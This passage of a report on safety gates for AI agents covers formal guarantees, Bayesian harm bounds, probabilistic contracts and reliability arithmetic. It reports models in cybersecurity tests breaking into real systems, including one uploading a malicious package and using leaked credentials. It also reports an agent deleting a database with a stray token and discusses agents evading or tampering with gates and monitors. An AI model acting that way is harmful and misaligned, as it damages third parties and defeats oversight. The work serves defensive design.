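- At levels 6 and 7, the search would eventually cover every input if it ran forever.
- At level 8, the tool can also state how much it has left uncovered after a limited time.
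- Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. The published error rates for Claude Code's classifier come from tests, so they belong near the bottom. The classifier's specification also ranks low, at level 2 of 7, because it is ordinary language that a model interprets. The payment cap's specification is at level 3 because it is hand-written and covers one limited property. Rules that hold in every possible world are at the top of the world-model scale because they need no predictions. The cap comes close to this, but it relies on details such as an accurate clock.

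Specifications get harder to write as a system's job becomes more open-ended. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their situation. Developers can use an easier measure that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system may find ways to score well on it and still cause harm.

Safety is sometimes easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the vehicle does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. The proof still needs an assumption about how reliably the vehicle detects people, and that assumption is the hardest part of the braking example to check.

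Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. At ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Estimating ε also raises the same problems as estimating a miss rate.

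They also argue, less convincingly, that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can plan well enough to be a serious danger. A plan can succeed with a model that is right about the few things the plan depends on, but a safety proof needs a model that includes every route to harm.

### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas. David Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

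In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning project within the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the project to tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

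Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its team still hopes to move into physical systems later, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified as a unit.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the weaker prospects for agreement, so it is not evidence that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But the programme will now produce less evidence that they can work in the physical world. Software is an easier place to start because a programming language can define exactly what each instruction does. A proof that a program never reads the wrong part of memory doesn't depend on predicting how people will behave.

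### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

When nobody knows which world model is right, a gate can consider several. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give each theory on a list a prior, the probability that it is true before any data arrive. Each observation raises the probability of the theories that predicted it well and lowers that of the others, and the updated probability is called the posterior. The gate blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a chance of harm.

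To decide which theories count as plausible, the gate ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps the nth theory if

P_n ≥ α × (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n)

where P_n is that theory's posterior and α is a cut-off that the operator chooses. A smaller α lets in less likely theories.

Suppose an agent proposes to empty a folder, and the gate has three theories about what the folder contains:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Counts as plausible if |
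|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.90 | 0.001 | Always |
| Temporary files and some logs | 0.09 | 0.02 | α is at most 0.09 / 0.99, or about 0.091 |
| A link to live customer data | 0.01 | 0.9 | α is at most 0.01 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.009, or about 0.012. The cautious value is the highest chance of harm among the plausible theories. It is 0.02 if α is between 0.01 and about 0.09, and 0.9 if α is 0.01 or less. A gate with a 5% limit would allow the deletion in the first case and block it in the second.

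The theorem says that if α is less than γ times the prior of the true theory, the chance that the cautious value ever falls below the true chance of harm is at most γ. Suppose the three theories began with equal priors of one third. For γ = 5%, α must be below about 0.017, so the operator could choose 0.016 and leave out the third theory. For γ = 1%, α must be below about 0.0033, which brings the third theory back in and blocks the deletion.

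The proof uses the same kind of bet as the alarm in *ToolChain-CRC*. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not grow on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior, and a small enough α always keeps the theory on the list.

Unlike conformal calibration, this guarantee doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. But it is still probabilistic, and Bengio and colleagues say their bounds are not hard. The risk that the gate permits also adds up across actions. If it allows actions with a chance of harm up to r, the total risk over H actions is at most γ + H × r. To keep the total to 1% over 1,000 actions, an operator could set γ to 0.5% and r to 0.0005%.

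### What caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each option but not which features increased the reward. This left 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. For γ = 5%, the theorem therefore requires α to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005.

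Over 10,000 runs, a gate with α close to zero prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the gate rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values let the agent do useful work, but the gate then performed only about as well as one that used the average chance of harm.

Averaging is also better for an operator who wants the best overall result, because the expected-loss rule requires the average. The cautious value makes more sense when a mistake would be intolerable and the operator can accept blocking many harmless actions.

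### If the true theory is missing

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero. If the folder is a backup that another company relies on, and no theory on the list includes that possibility, the gate may correctly calculate a low risk from wrong theories.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the theorem, argues that this assumption begs the question. Checking it would require showing that at least one theory describes the world correctly in every respect that matters for harm. In an open-ended setting, that amounts to solving the safety problem the bound was meant to address. The critique accepts the mathematics and presents its point as work that remains to be done, not a refutation.

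Bengio and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and present the theorem as a step towards a practical safeguard. One of the unsolved problems they list is finding bounds that work with partial explanations of the world, which might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. They also note that with independent observations from a fixed source, the posterior can settle on the theories closest to the truth even if the true one is missing. This gives only limited assurance, because the theory that best predicts ordinary events can still be wrong about a rare disaster.

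The criticism is more serious for an email to a stranger than for the vehicle. The vehicle's list could include every braking rate from 2 to 8 m/s², and engineers could test whether real roads stay within that range. Nobody can make a comparable list of everything that might follow from the email.

The posteriors are also difficult to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network, which will make errors, and they ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit those errors. An agent that exploited them would be attacking the gate, and the theorem doesn't cover the mistakes that would result.

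The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. One theory may predict actual harm and another recorded harm, and both fit the data equally well while the recording works. With a small enough α, the gate will probably keep both theories. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the gate can then block the first attempt to tamper.

### Contracts with a probability

Some researchers avoid needing a true theory by measuring how often each part of a system works. In a probabilistic contract, a component provides a stated property with at least a given probability, as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. This assurance is only probabilistic, so the component may still fail to provide the property.

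Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of such contracts, using the example of a care robot. A carer asks it to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and let residents rest. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules. The second uses sensor data to decide whether conditions are suitable, closing off a room where a medical procedure is under way and lowering the speed limit in a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movements and holds it still when a resident steps into its path. They argue that no single check can do all this, because each layer needs information that becomes available at a different time.

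If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three work) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, the whole system works at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related. If all three layers fail on the same runs, the figure is 99%. Shared failures do less damage here than with two gates that back each other up, because here one failing layer is enough to make a run unsafe.

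Bensalem and colleagues describe two other recent systems. Agent Behavioral Contracts sets a minimum probability that an agent follows its rules over a given number of steps, along with a confidence level. Pro2Guard learns from recorded runs how likely an agent is to move from one situation to another, then estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe one. Like other learned models, this simple world model is limited by the situations in its data. If no recorded agent ever found an administrator's password, the recordings contain no evidence of what an agent would do with one.

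These contracts assume that future runs resemble the measured ones, as conformal calibration does, instead of relying on the assumption about a true theory. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably for agents that use language models, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans. They prefer yes-or-no certification where it is achievable, but consider it out of reach for a whole system of this kind.

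They also want contracts that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong. The braking rule already does this for sensor error, since each extra metre of possible error adds one metre to the required distance. Doing the same for an agent's plans would require a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which researchers do not yet have.

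## What hard guarantees assume, and which actions need them

The payment cap holds for every transfer the agent could propose, but only if its clock and stored totals are correct and no payment can bypass it. Any of these assumptions could be false, which leads to the objection that hard guarantees are probabilistic too, so an operator might as well rely on a good model-based check.

It is true that a hard guarantee can fail. If the proof is valid, a forbidden transfer can get through only when an assumption fails, so

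P(any forbidden transfer gets through) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

The right side is never zero, but it doesn't grow with the number of attempts, as the risk from a miss rate does. Suppose a cap has a 1% chance of containing a hole that lets every transfer through, while a model judge misses 1% of forbidden transfers, independently. If an attacker tries 500 times, five transfers get through on average in both cases. The chance that at least one gets through is 99.3% with the judge and 1% with the cap, although if the cap does have the hole, all 500 get through.

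An engineer can also look for holes in a hard boundary in advance and close them permanently, whereas an improved judge will usually still miss something. The boundary's advantage therefore depends on whether anyone checks its assumptions.

### What has to be true

A gate with a fixed rule prevents harm only under four conditions:

- The specification covers the harm.
- Every route to the harmful effect passes through the gate.
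- The gate's code and the hardware under it work as intended.
- The facts that the gate receives are true.

Even a very thorough proof does not ensure that the first condition holds. The developers of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, acknowledge that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect. Routes around a gate are also easy to overlook. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated place. In one test of Claude Code's auto mode, 51 of the unsafe actions it missed never reached its classifier.

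If the checking code is small, it may be the smallest risk. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the program that checks proofs is small, itself verified and almost impossible to fool. Code outside the proof can still fail. A programmer who fed random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library, found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, a language for proofs.

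A gate that works perfectly can still allow an unsafe action if the facts it relies on are false. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never worked out her path. A safety check that relied on the same interpretation of the road would have been wrong too.

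Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer gates with their own simple source of facts. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area without relying on the AI that flies it. By the same reasoning, a payment gate should read the day's total from its own records or the bank's, never from the agent's summary.

### Tests that were open to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are separate from the AISI incident described earlier. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a target machine and was wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic had earlier attributed three of the incidents to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

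Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security vendor's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and its name matched the fictional target's.

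Isolating the tests from the internet would have been a hard boundary, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents. But the prompt described isolation that wasn't in place. A short script that tried to reach an outside address before each test, and cancelled the test if it got a response, would probably have exposed the mistake. Finding the mistake afterwards was much harder. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests with internet access, and a later search covered 481 million.

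The specification was also incomplete because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. If the network had enforced a fixed list of permitted addresses, no person or model would have had to judge whether the internet was real.

Anthropic tried model-based checks on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and they did fairly well. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. But a set of monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning argued convincingly that everything was simulated. The false premise that misled the agent would also have misled the monitors.

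### Proofs with stated limits

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how to make such assumptions explicit. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V chip.

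Within those limits, the proofs establish that a program exits normally on every input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They would also hold for a library that misread a $100 invoice as $1,000 and then exited normally.

Operators can enforce some of these limits. A check that rejects files of 64 MB or more makes the size assumption true. Operators can't enforce exchangeability, because no program can make next month's emails resemble last year's.

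Overcoming other limits requires new proofs. Many computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published about a week after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof that covers a Linux process running an entire x86 program. The proof applies to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

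As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code had an AI model turn a software kit for building agents into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this result but point out that it does not establish that the code is correct, since a checked proof applies only to its own formal model and specification.

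People can also disagree about what a proof covers. In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software describes publishing five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An operator should ask which code, property and machine a proof covers.

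### A component that may be perfect

A simple gate can add a measurable amount of safety to a fallible one, even when nobody is certain that the simple gate is free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) worked out how much in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

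Let p_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the whole system can fail only if B is imperfect.
2. At worst, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The whole system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect.
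3. B's imperfection is a lasting fact about its design. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the probabilities multiply.

P(whole system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is, for illustration, 10⁻², multiplying them gives a bound of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. The failure rates of two fallible gates can't simply be multiplied this way, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

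Over a long run of H demands, the probability of any failure is at most H × p_A × p_B. It is also at most p_B, because B never fails if it is perfect. Over 10,000 demands, the first bound is 10% and the second is 1%. If an attacker learns to fool A every time, p_A rises to 1, but the probability of any failure is still at most 1%.

For an AI agent, A could be a model judge and B a payment cap, as long as either can block a transfer. The bound would then cover transfers above the cap but not fraudulent ones below it.

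p_B is a degree of belief based on a simple design, proofs and a clean test record, and cannot be found by counting failures. A single failure in testing disproves perfection. Beliefs about the two systems can also affect each other. If A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the task, and so doubt B as well. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continues the work on this problem for pairs of systems in which one is "quasi-perfect".

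### When two checks share a flaw

To allow for problems common to both systems, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability of a shared flaw:

P(whole system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, cautious value for C. If the product is also 10⁻⁵, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making B ten times more trustworthy reduces the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C stays the same.

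A gap in a shared specification is a flaw of this kind. Suppose an operator's definition of personal data leaves out health details, and the operator uses it both to instruct a model judge and to build a fixed filter. An email about a customer's surgery can then pass both checks every time, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail. Testing may not reveal the gap if the people who label the test emails use the same definition.

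Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining safety measures depends heavily on whether they fail together. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time and do so independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the failure rate is still 10%, the same as with one measure.

They then checked seven methods of making AI models safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that are cheap to use with current models (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having weaker models supervise stronger ones) were vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model behaved well in training but differently in new situations.

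These ratings are exploratory judgements about how developers make models safe, not about gates. But the model that judges an action has often had much the same training as the agent that proposed it, so the two may share weaknesses. A payment cap isn't trained, so it can't fail because of bad training, but its specification can still be too narrow. Dung and Mai also mention this as a way for mathematically guaranteed safety to fail.

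### The dispute over proofs for AI safety

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proofs are the only hope for reliably controlling very capable AI. They proposed that computer hardware should run an AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets safety requirements. No system, however intelligent, can do what a proof correctly rules out.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody is likely to obtain such strong proofs soon for AI that acts in the physical world. One of his examples was a machine that makes DNA to order. An estimate that it would produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time would be far less useful than a guarantee that it never would, because a single failure could be a disaster and some people would try to cause one.

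A defender replied that Dickson had misdescribed the approach, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that include probabilities, and verifiers of different strengths. The defender also thought an ambitious goal was useful even if its strongest version turned out to be impossible. Dickson answered that the most important threats involve adversaries, against whom only near-certainty would help. He also suspected that a proof giving 50% confidence would need a model of the world almost as detailed as a proof giving near-certainty would need.

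Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "1%". If the machine fills 1% of dangerous orders, a determined attacker succeeds after about 100 orders on average. If there is a 1% chance that its screening has a hole, there is a 99% chance that the attacker will never succeed, however many orders they place. Dickson's point about adversaries is very strong in the first case and much weaker in the second.

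A hard guarantee also needs a rule that a program can check. A program can check "never make a sequence on this list", but not "never make a pathogen", because nobody has defined "pathogen" formally enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative and favour simple, well-understood guards around AI components.

Writing proofs takes far less effort than it did in 2024. Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project with Theorem. This weakens the objection that proofs take too much work, but it doesn't make the physical world easier to model. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has made the protocols of the messaging app Signal an early target for verification. Like ARIA's new plan, this applies proofs to systems that mathematics can describe well.

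### How older safety fields use both

Other fields combine strict rules with limits on failure rates. The safety standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability. A safety function that acts only on demand must fail less than once in ten demands at level 1 and less than once in 10,000 at level 4. For software, the standard also prescribes stricter design and checking methods at higher levels.

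The aviation rule described earlier also has two parts, a numerical limit and a ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the figure of one in a billion per hour. All the aircraft of one type may together make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and regulators don't expect a catastrophic failure on any of those flights.

Analysis of the design makes such a target achievable. Running for n hours without failure gives, alone, only a 50% chance of another n. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby show that it will probably run for another 10n. A test of 10,000 hours without failure can then support 100,000 hours of service in the first year, and that experience supports the next period, though early users bear more of the risk.

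This method could apply to the short program that enforces a payment cap, but it doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody can inspect one and become 95% confident that it has no faults.

Nuclear safety uses two kinds of analysis. A deterministic analysis assumes a particular accident has happened and shows that the plant would stay within safe limits. A probabilistic analysis estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to damage. Plants also have several layers of protection, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as an ordinary control system, a second system that intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits, and a simple shutdown system as the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but shutdowns are expensive, and the other two systems make them rare.

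An operator of AI agents could also do both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. The deterministic analysis would assume that an attacker controls the agent and that the model judge approves everything. If all transfers combined are limited to $5,000 a day, the attacker can take at most $5,000 a day until someone notices. The probabilistic analysis would estimate how often the agent makes mistaken payments within that limit in normal use.

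### Matching guarantees to actions

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a sensible order for such checks, although the draft reports no experiments. Hard constraints first rule out whatever is not allowed. Confidence then helps decide whether to proceed, retry, ask a person or stop. The table follows that order, and its last column marks which rows are inference and what those inferences are based on.

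| Kind of action | Minimum guarantee | Role of confidence scores | If the gate cannot decide | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and cheap | A measured error rate and a tested way to undo the action | Decide alone, by the expected-loss rule | Go ahead, keep a record and tell the user | Author's inference from the expected-loss rule |
| Costly but capped | A hard limit on total loss, with a measured or calibrated error rate below it | Choose which permitted actions to hold for review | Hold the action until a person checks it | Author's inference from the payment cap |
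| Irreversible and severe | A hard boundary that no single failure can defeat | Add blocks, but never permit what a rule forbids | Refuse, and leave the action to a person | Author's inference from the aviation rule |
| Harmful only by meaning or context | Hard limits on recipients, data sources or volume, plus a calibrated bound on misses for named groups | Make most of the remaining decisions | Save a draft and ask a specific question | Author's inference from the limits of fixed rules |

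Asking a person for approval is a weak fallback if it happens often. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so approval requests should be rare and show exactly what the action would do.

Operators can often make an action safer by changing the system around it. Deleting a database is irreversible and severe if no other copy exists, but much less serious if the provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does. A payment service could wait an hour before sending money to a new recipient, giving the user time to cancel.

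### The email and payments assistant

Saving a draft or moving an entry in the user's own calendar is easy to undo, and a mistake does little harm. If the assistant has no usable confidence score for such a change, it can make the change and tell the user how to undo it. But if moving the entry sends new invitations to outsiders, the assistant should treat the move like sending an email.

Ordinary payments can lose money, but limits cap the loss. The gate enforces one limit per recipient and another on all transfers combined, and a score flags unusual payments within those limits, such as a first payment to a new account. If the gate can't read the day's total, it has to hold the payment, because it can't enforce the combined limit without that total.

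Emptying the user's savings account is irreversible and severe. The assistant's bank credential should not permit it, and the gate should also block it, so that a mistake in one doesn't let the transfer through. The user can make that transfer directly with the bank. The revocation rule also needs a hard boundary because the user has withdrawn permission, even though a single late email may do little harm. If the gate can't confirm that the user still permits access, it blocks the email.

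The personal-data rule needs a judgement about meaning. In an invented example, the assistant sends 5,000 emails a year to people who aren't on the approved list, and one in 500 would leak personal data. Without a gate, that would cause ten leaks a year. A rule that blocks anything taken from the customer files stops six of them. A model judge checks the remaining emails and misses 5% of the other four leaks, which averages one leak every five years.

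An attacker could fool the judge more often than that, but could not get text from the customer files past the rule, as long as the software correctly tracks where each piece of text came from. A leak every five years may be acceptable for most addresses, but not for the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. Nothing guarantees that the judge will recognise that address in every message, so the assistant should not have access to it.
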